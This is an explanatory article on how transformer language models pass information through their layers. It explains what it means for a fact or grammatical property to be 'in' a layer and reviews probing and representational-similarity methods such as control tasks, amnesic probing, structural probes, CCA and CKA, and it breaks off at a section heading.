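# How transformer language models process information layer by layer, and where they handle facts

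## How information moves through a transformer's layers

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a translation system, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the network consists of layers, which share one design but have different learned weights. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, has 32 layers, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. Text enters the bottom layer as a list of vectors, each layer adjusts the vectors, and the model computes its prediction from the top layer's output.

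Training adjusts a transformer's weights until its predictions are good, but nobody assigns jobs to the layers, so researchers have to discover afterwards what each one does. Since the late 2010s they have looked for layers that handle grammar, layers that handle meaning, and layers that hold facts such as the capital of France. Their results conflict in places, partly because researchers mean different things when they say a fact is "in" a layer. The reasons depend on how the layers pass information along, which the prompt "The capital of France is" is enough to show.

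### From tokens to hidden states

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "The capital of France is" typically yields five tokens, one for each word. An embedding matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the five matching rows become the model's starting vectors. The row for "France" is the same whatever text surrounds it. Models encode word order separately, and many recent ones do so inside the attention computation.

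From then on the model keeps one vector for each token position and changes it layer by layer. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Write h(l) for the hidden state after l layers, so that h(0) is the embedding. The next layer changes it by addition:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

The two added terms come from the two parts of the layer, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In most models, the attention part runs first, and the MLP then works on h(l) plus the attention output. A few models, including GPT-J, run both parts on h(l) in parallel. GPT-J is an open model from 2021 that appears in many studies of how models handle facts.

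Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the last hidden state is the original embedding plus the output of every attention part and every MLP at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing.

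The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to keep training stable. Current models rescale a copy of the vector before each part of the layer and do not rescale the running sum itself. Early transformers normalised after each part, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). In those models, normalisation rescales the sum at every step, so pure addition describes them less accurately.

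### Why only attention moves information between positions

Each attention part contains several heads, which work in parallel. For the position of "is", a head multiplies the hidden state there by one weight matrix to get a query vector, and multiplies the hidden states of all five positions by another to get key vectors. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger its attention weight, and the weights add up to one. The head then adds up the hidden states in those proportions and transforms the result. In simplified notation:

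head output at position i = Σ a(i, j) · h(j) · W, summed over all positions j up to i

Here h(j) is the hidden state at position j, a(i, j) is the attention weight, and W is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies and in what form. If a head updating the "is" position gives "France" a weight of 0.9, it adds mostly a transformed copy of the hidden state at "France" in that layer.

An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons compares the hidden state with an input pattern and, depending on how well the two match, adds a larger or smaller multiple of its own output vector:

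MLP output = Σ n(u) · v(u), summed over all neurons u

The activation n(u) depends only on the hidden state at the same position, and v(u) is the neuron's fixed output vector. The MLP at "is" therefore has no access to the word "France" until an attention head copies information from that word's position. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but for the France prompt it could only guess what usually follows "is".

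Many recent models replace the single MLP with several, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Information still moves between positions in the same way. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that all tokens share the same attention layers, and that each expert takes its input from the same residual stream and adds its output to it.

Timing also limits attention, which matters for any claim about where a fact becomes available. A head in layer 10 reads the hidden states produced by layer 9. If the layers at the "France" position add nothing about Paris until layer 12, heads in layer 10 cannot carry "Paris" over to "is". The first heads that can are in layer 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a head may therefore have to compute something that an earlier position also computes, because the result at that position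 comes too late for the head to use.

After the top layer, the output matrix converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Apart from the last normalisation, the scores are a linear function of the hidden state, which is itself a sum, so researchers can split the score for "Paris" into separate contributions from each head and each MLP. The model makes a prediction at every position. For example, it uses the top hidden state at "France" to predict the next token, "is".

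### Why early information can last

Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so something that layer 2 adds is still part of the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, and suggest that they do so because space in the residual stream is scarce. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model together have a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results.

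Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured whether layers in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B mostly add information or cancel it. They compared the direction of each layer's output with the direction of the residual stream it joins. Similar directions suggest that the layer reinforces what is already there, and opposite directions suggest that it erases it. After an early stretch of reinforcement, most layers in the first half leaned towards erasure, and around the middle the pattern flipped back to reinforcement. The measure is crude because one vector can carry many pieces of information, so a layer may erase some while adding others. Still, the result is a reason to check in each case whether information persisted, since the architecture allows persistence but does not guarantee it.

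### Left-to-right, masked and translation models

What a hidden state can contain also depends on which positions attention may draw on, and three designs differ here.

In left-to-right models, such as the GPT and Llama families, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In the France prompt, the hidden state at "capital" cannot contain information from the later word "France", however many layers the model has. The hidden state at "France" can combine the country with the words "capital of", because they came before it. If the prompt were "France has as its capital", the hidden state at "France" could not include information from "capital", because that word would come later.

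Masked models let every position draw on the whole text in both directions. The best-known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. It is trained to fill in hidden tokens. If "capital" is hidden in "The capital of France is Paris", BERT can use "Paris" to recover it. Even the position of "The" can pick up information about France.

Encoder-decoder models, the original design for translation, consist of two stacks. The encoder processes the source sentence, and every position can draw on every other, as in BERT. The decoder produces the translation from left to right. Each decoder layer has an extra attention part that draws on the encoder's final hidden states, so it adds three terms to the residual stream, while a layer in other models adds two. When producing "Frankreich", the decoder can use the entire English sentence but only the German words that come before it.

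Ferrando and colleagues write about left-to-right models but judge that most of what they describe remains relevant for the other two designs. That seems right for the components but less safe for what each layer does, because the top layers serve different training goals. At the position of "France", a left-to-right model is trained to predict the next word, while BERT is trained to predict the word at that same position.

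### Four meanings of "in a layer"

Suppose someone reports that the capital of France is in layer 15 of some model. This could mean any of the following.

- Readable: from the hidden states after layer 15, a small trained classifier (a probe) can recover the answer "Paris".
- Output-ready: the model's own output matrix, applied directly to a hidden state after layer 15, already favours "Paris". Researchers call this test the logit lens.
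- Needed: if someone changes a hidden state or a component at layer 15, the model's answer changes.
- Stored: the weights of layer 15 hold the link between France and Paris, so the information originates there and does not come from the prompt or from other layers.

The hidden state at the France position can contain the answer in a form that a linear map can recover but the output matrix can't read well. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) took hidden states of subjects such as "Miles Davis" from the intermediate layers of GPT-J. For each of 47 relations, they estimated a linear map from the subject's hidden state to the answer. For almost half of the relations, the map agreed with the model's own prediction more than 60% of the time. Applying the output matrix directly to the same hidden states worked poorly. *Geometric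 Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that trained linear maps could recover answers from subject hidden states in all five language models it covers.

Part of the explanation is that the model also has to predict the next word at the subject's position. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, applied the output matrix of Phi-2 to the hidden state at "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". Both projections favoured "is". Subtracting one hidden state from the other removed that shared prediction and left words about places for the capital prompt and words about money for the currency prompt. One token later, at "is", the same subtraction gave Tokyo, London, Paris and Beijing for the capital prompt and yen, dollar and yuan for the currency prompt. The results for France were similar, though noisier for the capital prompt. The hidden state at the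 country's position therefore carried information about the relation, but candidate answers appeared only at the position where the model had to produce one.

Even at the final position, the layer at which "Paris" appears depends on the method used to read the hidden states. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used the prompt "The capital of France is" in a 32-layer model. With the logit lens, "Paris" became the top prediction around layer 24 or 25. With Patchscopes, which inserts the hidden state into a second run of a model and generates text from it, "Paris" appeared by layer 6. One possible reason for this gap of about 18 layers is that the second run's own layers can finish processing that the first run had only begun.

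Researchers have to intervene in the model's computation to find out whether the answer needs a piece of information at some layer. In an ablation, they remove a component's output or replace it with an uninformative value, then check whether the answer gets worse. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run into another. For example, they could save the hidden state at "Japan" after layer 15 from "The capital of Japan is", use it to replace the one at "France" in "The capital of France is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Tokyo. If it does, the layers after 15 were still using information from that position.

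Information can be readable from a hidden state without being needed for the model's answer. For example, a probe may well recover "Paris" from the top hidden state at "France", but replacing that state with random numbers would not change the answer, because no attention remains after the top layer to carry information from "France" to "is". In practice, this separation between readable and needed seems to begin much lower. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions only, layers in the second half had almost no effect on the computation at later positions, except for a few at the very top. They used a handful of mathematics problems, so the exact depth may differ for facts.

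*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the same separation inside a single hidden state. Removing features that both a probe and the model relied on flipped the model's true-or-false answers far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer hidden states changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

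A component can also be necessary for an answer without storing the fact. At h(0), the answer depends entirely on the embedding of "France" (swapping in "Japan" gives Tokyo), but that embedding mainly identifies the word. Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps did much worse on raw embeddings than on later hidden states, which suggests that the early layers supply much of the information the maps extract. Similarly, the answer may fail without a head that copies "Paris" from one position to another, even if the fact comes from an MLP several layers earlier. For this reason, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory in brains and language models, warns against looking for one storage location. Sometimes no layer stores the answer, because the prompt supplies it. Ma and Wolfinger told models that Marseille and Lyon had swapped names in a fictional world, then asked which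 city the Louvre is in. With prompts of this type, most models named one of the two irrelevant cities more than 90% of the time.

Interventions can also mislead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may have used the removed information even if its answer doesn't change, because a second copy or another route may preserve the behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads, to a degree that varies by input. They also note that a changed answer shows that a component matters, but not what it does. Ablating either the MLP that produced "Paris" or the head that copies it could change the answer, so the test would not distinguish their roles.

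### Comparing models of different depth

Layer 16 is halfway up Phi-2 but only a sixth of the way up GPT-3, so researchers who compare models often use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

Csordás and colleagues offer some evidence that relative depth is the right scale for comparing layers. They took two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and for every pair of layers trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden states from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model appeared to spread similar work over more layers, in smaller steps, rather than use the extra layers for something new. However, both models come from the same developer, and some stretches of layers were easier to predict than others. Relative depth is a reasonable first guess at which layers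 correspond, but it is less reliable when the models differ in design or training data.

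## Probing: what can be read from each layer

A probe tests whether information can be read from a layer, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "in a layer". Most probing studies have looked for grammar because linguists had already labelled large collections of text with parts of speech, sentence structure and the roles that words play. Researchers could use these labels to train and score their classifiers. Their methods, and the objections to them, apply equally to probes for facts.

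### Training a probe

To test whether a model's hidden states after layer 8 contain information about part of speech, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model and saves each word's hidden state after that layer. They train a small classifier to predict "noun", "verb" or another label from that hidden state alone, then score it on sentences it was not trained on. Repeating this for every layer shows how the score changes through the model.

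The model's weights stay frozen, so training changes only the probe. If the weights could change too, training might alter the hidden states to fit the labels, and the probe's score would no longer measure what the model had learned from predicting text.

The simplest probe is linear. For each label k it has a weight vector w(k) and a constant b(k), and it picks the label with the highest score:

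score(k) = w(k) · h(l) + b(k)

A small MLP is a more flexible probe because it can pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures. That flexibility is also a weakness, since the probe can compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the layer.

Some properties are relations between words. In "Vinken will join the board", the board is the thing Vinken joins. A probe for this relation receives only the hidden states at "join" and "the board", so any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

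### Two measures of depth in BERT

Older language software worked in a fixed order. It tagged parts of speech, then worked out the sentence's structure, then who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally which expressions referred to the same person or thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used eight probing tasks to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

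They did not simply compare single layers, because information about a word may be spread over several layers and upper layers may discard some of it. Instead, each probe received a weighted mix of the hidden states from all layers:

mixed state = γ · Σ s(l) · h(l), summed over layers 0 to L

The weights s(l) add up to one, and training sets them together with the probe. The factor γ only rescales the result. The average layer number under these weights is the centre of gravity:

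centre of gravity = Σ l · s(l)

A probe that puts half its weight on layer 10 and half on layer 14 has a centre of gravity of 12. A high value means the upper layers were most useful to a probe with access to the whole model, but it doesn't show how many layers would have been enough.

To find that out, Tenney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each depth. One had access only to the embeddings (layer 0), the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain Δ(l) is the improvement in score when layer l joins the mix, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

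expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), summed over layers 1 to L

For example, suppose probes reading up to layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 80, 85, 93 and 95. The gains are 5, 8 and 2, so the expected layer is (1×5 + 2×8 + 3×2)/15 = 1.8. The calculation leaves out the 80 points at layer 0, because the probe scored them without any context, and the 5 points that no probe reached.

Part of speech came earliest in BERT, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles and coreference. The two measures gave very different depths. In the 24-layer version of BERT, most of the gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. For instance, a probe using only the embeddings got 89% of part-of-speech tags right. The hard cases needed more layers, and the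 largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layer that still improved the score. A low expected layer therefore means that most examples are easy, though a few may still need most of the model.

The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, but they were close to uniform for two of the semantic tasks, on relations between nouns and finer properties of semantic roles. Scores on those two tasks kept improving through nearly all layers. In the 12-layer version of BERT, the tasks followed the same general order at roughly the same relative depths.

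The order is an average, and single sentences can depart from it. On a poster about the study, Tenney and colleagues describe how probes on the 12-layer model labelled "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". By layer 2 or 3, the probes had identified Toronto as the one being "smoked", and between layers 3 and 7 its label changed from place to organisation, meaning the sports team. The semantic role was settled before the type of name, the reverse of the usual order. The sentence "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where China Today is a television network, followed the usual order more closely. The label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5, and its role as the one doing the blacking out emerged in layers 6 to 9.

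### Information spread across layers

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found a similar order in Dutch in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* They probed a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one trained on 104 languages, each with 12 layers. The learned weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then fell, with earlier peaks in the multilingual model. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the top layers lose information about a word's general properties because BERT has to turn its hidden states back into specific words at the end.

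They then studied part-of-speech tagging with a separate probe for each layer. Every probe on both models was right for 85% of the test words, so they analysed the remaining 1,720. On closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, scores rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Scores for verbs kept improving for longer than those for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers. An overall peak for part of speech therefore averages over word classes whose scores change quite differently across layers.

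At some layers, the single-layer probe got worse while the probe with access to all layers so far got better. These layers added useful information while making other information harder to read. The measurements of layer outputs in Llama 3.1 70B are consistent with this, since many layers partly cancelled what was already in the residual stream.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) questioned whether BERT's layers capture surface features first, then syntax, then meaning, as a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues had reported. In the 2019 results for 12-layer BERT, probes for the two surface features, sentence length and the presence of particular words, did best at layers 3 and 4. The three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic tasks at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12, so only the surface tasks were clearly separate. The rank correlation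 between layer and type of task was 0.596 overall, but 0.269 without the surface tasks. Some of the peaks also rested on tiny differences. For example, scores for tense differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

The results of Tenney and colleagues held up on only one of two measures. The traditional order of the tasks correlated strongly with their expected layers (r = 0.933) but weakly with their centres of gravity (r = 0.319, which could easily be chance with eight tasks). Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because layer 12 comes after layer 6 but is not necessarily twice as far along in the processing.

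A high expected layer can also come from gains spread across all the layers. If all 24 layers improved the score equally, the expected layer would be 12.5, although layer 12 would be no more important than layer 2. Something like this happened with the semantic tasks, whose gains were spread more evenly than those of the syntactic tasks. For all eight tasks, the largest single gain came in the first four layers, and for six of them it came in layer 1. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running side by side through all the layers. The original finding still holds in a more modest form, in that semantic tasks keep benefiting from additional layers for longer than syntactic tasks do.

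Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns weights for both layers and token positions, separately for each sentence, and trained it from 20 random starting points. It again separated surface tasks from the rest, but not syntactic tasks from semantic ones. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences and between runs. On a task about swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation of this layer across sentences was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another. The token positions were much more consistent than the layers. For tense, the weight fell on the verb or its ending at almost every layer, and for whether the subject was singular or plural, it fell on the subject noun.

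### Beyond BERT: syntax and word meaning

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers that were available by July 2025. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Among the 56 probing studies that gave a location, middle layers most often scored best.

The evidence for the middle layers comes from many papers but a narrow range of models and languages. BERT and its variants supply 58% of the results in the review, and 69% of the papers cover only English. Researchers also draw the line between "middle" and "upper" differently, and most describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers but also present in other layers. The 85% figure probably overstates how often probing works, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. The review also leaves out encoder-decoder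 models, so probes of translation encoders are separate evidence.

In the review, probes also succeeded about equally often on all kinds of syntax, but the models themselves handled some kinds better than others. For example, they were better at agreement than at phenomena that depend on both syntax and meaning. If a probe succeeds regardless of how well the model handles a phenomenon, its success is weak evidence of the model's competence.

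Researchers have given newer and larger models more attention when studying word meaning. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed five encoder models, including BERT, and five left-to-right models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. They used linear probes to predict 58 features of English words from each word's hidden state at each layer. The features came mostly from human ratings and experiments, and included how concrete a word is, how positive it feels, how quickly people recognise it and how often it appears in text.

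Probes recovered frequency and other properties of word use best from earlier layers, and emotional, sensory and social aspects of meaning from later ones. This order was broadly similar across the ten models, and most similar among models of the same design. By the study's main score, the final layer was not the best layer for any feature in any model. In the left-to-right models, less than 1% of the best layers were in the top fifth. Many applications use the final layer's hidden state to represent the meaning of a text, but an earlier layer would be better for features like these.

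The exact depth of the best layer depended on how Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained the hidden state. They gave the model the word alone, put it in the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", or averaged its hidden states over 50 real sentences. Isolated words gave lower scores and later peaks. With context, scores varied less across layers, and large parts of the network stayed within 80 to 90% of the best score, so the position of the single best layer means little. The best layer also depended on the choice of score. In the encoders, the fifth of layers nearest the output contained 7% of the best layers by the main score, which subtracts the result for shuffled ratings, but 30% by the plain fit to the ratings.

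### When the probe does the work

That subtraction is a response to the old objection that a probe's score may reflect what the probe learned from the labels more than what the language model computed. A probe is itself a trained model, and with enough flexibility and data it can learn a task from almost any input that identifies the words.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Run" might always be a noun and "quickly" always a verb. No language model has any reason to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

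selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on real tags and 70% on random ones has a selectivity of 25 points. A probe that scores 96% and 92% is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points, so its accuracy is poor evidence about the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. On the harder task of finding which words are grammatically linked, MLPs were more accurate, and changes to their design could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy. The test is still used, and a 2026 review by Barez and colleagues presents it as the way to check whether high accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity.

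The objection is stronger against a claim about one layer than against a comparison of layers. If the same type of probe scores 95% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 2, the probe's capacity alone cannot explain the difference. But some layers preserve a word's identity more clearly than others, and a probe that memorises words can score higher on those layers.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks for being unlike any real language task. The English word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. They agree that probes need a baseline but reject using control tasks to construct it.

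*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. A probe built from prompts scored 94% on part of speech and 74% on random labels. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests suggested it was the most selective. The control works only if hidden states contain nothing useful for predicting the random labels, but those labels depend on word identity, which hidden states carry, especially near the embeddings. Subtracting the control score can therefore give a layer a lower selectivity score for preserving words well.

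Voita and Titov suggested a different score in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measure how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits the probe too, so its complexity adds to the cost:

description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe's predictions

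Suppose 1,000 words each have one of four equally common labels. Without a probe, encoding each label takes two bits, or 2,000 bits in total. If a probe always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, each label needs only −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits, which comes to about 152 bits for all 1,000. If the probe itself takes 300 bits to describe, the total is 452. With random labels, a probe might predict equally well, but it would have to store a label for each distinct word. For 500 distinct words, that table alone takes 1,000 bits, which brings the total to at least 1,152, so description length distinguishes the two probes even though their accuracy is the same.

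Voita and Titov tested description length on Hewitt and Liang's data, using an MLP probe whose default settings were known to give low selectivity. The results were sensible even without tuning those settings. Description length is better than accuracy at measuring how easily a probe can extract a property, but it still needs labels, unlike the geometric comparisons in the next section. It also doesn't show whether the model itself extracts the property.

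### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues addressed that question by removing what the probe had found. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this until a new linear probe could do no better than guessing. They then ran the remaining layers on the altered states and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. As a control, they compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

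For types of names, the results broadly agreed with those of Tenney and colleagues. Later layers mattered more, and removing this information at layer 11 of the 12-layer model lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. Removing part of speech also did the most damage at layer 11, even though Tenney and colleagues had placed it first and probes could recover it with over 80% accuracy at every layer. When BERT had to fill in a masked word, layer 12 and the layers around layer 3 mattered most.

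Removals at different layers are hard to compare because later layers can rebuild a deleted property from other information. After a removal at layer 3, many layers remain to do this, but after one at layer 11, only a single layer remains. Late removals may look more damaging for that reason alone. The deleted directions may also carry other properties that correlate with part of speech. *Amnesic Probing* therefore gives good evidence that readability and importance vary differently across layers, but weaker evidence about which layer uses part of speech.

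If probes measured usable knowledge of syntax, models with higher probe scores should also make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including BERT-like models, GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. Their main tool was the structural probe, which looks for the grammatical links between words. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", "cat" links directly to "moves", although four words stand between them. The probe learns a matrix B such that a distance between hidden states matches the number of links between the words:

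distance(i, j) = ‖B · (h(i) − h(j))‖²

The predicted tree is the one that connects all the words with the smallest total distance, and its score is the share of true links it contains. For most models, the best layer was in the first half.

Agarwal and colleagues measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each.

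Across the 32 models, none of three types of syntax probe significantly predicted BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only accuracy on the agreement of words like "themselves" correlated significantly with probe scores, and only for two of the probes. Even that result may mean little, because a control probe for similarity in word meaning rather than syntax predicted how well models handled irregular word forms.

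An overall tree score might be too coarse, so they also checked the link that mattered for each sentence, such as that between a subject and its verb. In three of four difficult test sets, for most models, the probe's result on that link and the model's result on the pair were both right or both wrong only 40 to 60% of the time. Two unrelated outcomes that each succeed half the time would match about as often.

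Part of the mismatch may come from the probe. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that structural probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and the 24-layer BERT were biased towards linking words that stand close together. When adverbs pushed the subject and verb three words apart, accuracy on that link fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe did much better overall than raw distances between hidden states, but no better on very deeply nested links in ordinary text. The predictability of the words made little difference.

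Several BLiMP tests depend on these same distant and nested links, and a model may handle such a link correctly in a form that a structural probe misses. The result of Agarwal and colleagues shows that a probe score is a poor substitute for testing what a model does. It does not show that models ignore the syntax in their hidden states, and the study included no interventions that could test whether they do.

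*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, September 2026) reports the reverse mismatch, where the probe succeeds and the model fails. It tested seven models on 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, each with a verb that determines who performs a later action. Half were like "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one leaving. The other half were like "John promised Mary to leave", where it is John, so a model that picks the nearest name gets it wrong. The gap was largest for the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, which answered 25.0% of the "promise" questions correctly, while a linear probe identified the right person with 90.3% accuracy. The logit lens's accuracy was between the two.

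Several details make this gap less impressive. Only 24 of the sentences are of the "promise" type, so an accuracy of 0.250 means six correct answers. The probe's score is the best over all layers and five choices of token positions, which makes a high score by chance more likely, while the model's answers were not selected this way. The probe may also have learned to link particular verbs to answers. All eight German "promise" sentences use the same verb, so a probe could learn that this word means "choose the first name". When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs left out of training, accuracy on the "promise" sentences fell sharply in the six smaller models. Only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did about as well on unseen verbs (0.944) as on unseen sentences with familiar verbs (0.958).

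The comparison is cleaner for that larger model. When it had to choose between two paraphrases, its accuracy on the "promise" sentences was 0.583, against 1.000 for the best probe. But the order of the options seems to explain much of the failure, since the model scored 0.938 and 0.958 in versions of the test that averaged over both orders. With the same correction, the smallest instruction-tuned model scored 0.500 and 0.646, so its gap with the probe remains, but part of the probe's advantage probably comes from detecting verbs.

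Lu and colleagues' interventions give better evidence about whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, they pushed the hidden states along the direction the probe had identified, at several strengths, and no answer changed as intended. They also copied in hidden states from other sentences of the same type. Copying worked best at layer 26, ten layers above the probe's best layer, and the larger instruction-tuned model showed the same ten-layer difference. In two models without instruction tuning, the best layers for probing and copying were the same or close together. Of the four models, these were the only two in which the layer with the best probe score was a reasonable guide to where the answer could be changed.

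## Comparing layers by their geometry

Probes can only detect properties that someone has labelled, but researchers can also compare layers without labels. They run the same text through a model and measure how the hidden states lie relative to one another after each layer. This shows where a model changes its hidden states most and whether different models change them in similar ways. Researchers usually need other evidence to work out what the changes mean.

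### Measures that need no labels

Suppose a researcher saves the hidden states of the same tokens after two layers, from one model or two, as matrices X and Y with one row per token. If the layers come from different models, comparing the matrices entry by entry makes no sense, because dimension 7 in one model doesn't correspond to dimension 7 in the other.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this problem. It finds the weighted sum of X's dimensions and the weighted sum of Y's dimensions that correlate most strongly across the tokens. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The average is 1 if one layer is a reversible linear transformation of the other. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) argues that this property suits neural networks, because a layer's output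 usually goes through such a transformation before later layers use it.

Some of these correlations come from directions in which the hidden states barely vary. A variant, SVCCA, drops the directions with the least variance before computing correlations, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity.

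CCA also fails when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are examples, because the score is then the same whatever the layer contains. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved this and proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA). It measures whether tokens that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. After subtracting the mean of each column, linear CKA is:

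CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A CKA of 1 means both layers arrange the tokens in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. A CKA of 0 means no dimension of one layer correlates with any dimension of the other. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) warns that a high value doesn't show that one layer copies the other. If a layer rotated every hidden state, CKA would still be 1, but the output matrix would give different predictions.

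Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They checked whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. It was 99.3% of the time when measured with CKA, and at most 15.1% of the time with any version of CCA. On translation transformers, the differences between measures were small and all of them passed the test, so the image results don't justify dismissing CCA studies of transformers.

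CKA and CCA can still disagree sharply, because CKA weights directions by their variance while CCA counts them equally. Suppose two layers each have 100 independent directions and share only one. If the shared direction has a variance of 100 and each of the others has a variance of 1, CKA is 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99, while the average squared correlation in CCA is 0.01. Kornblith and colleagues call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it is unclear which aspects of the hidden states a measure should compare.

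Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing a hidden state reduces uncertainty about something else, such as which token entered the model at that position. Researchers have to estimate it, for instance by grouping hidden states into clusters and counting how often each token appears in each cluster. This method mostly detects information that affects which hidden states lie close together, so a lower estimate may only mean that token identity has become less prominent, even though the hidden states still contain it.

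Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where points lie within a small neighbourhood. Points on a curved sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a central stretch of layers with high intrinsic dimension in all five language models they studied. The hidden states in this stretch were the first to work well for other tasks, and one model's hidden states there predicted another's. Models in which the stretch began earlier also predicted text better, although five models are few for such a comparison.

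### One architecture, three training objectives

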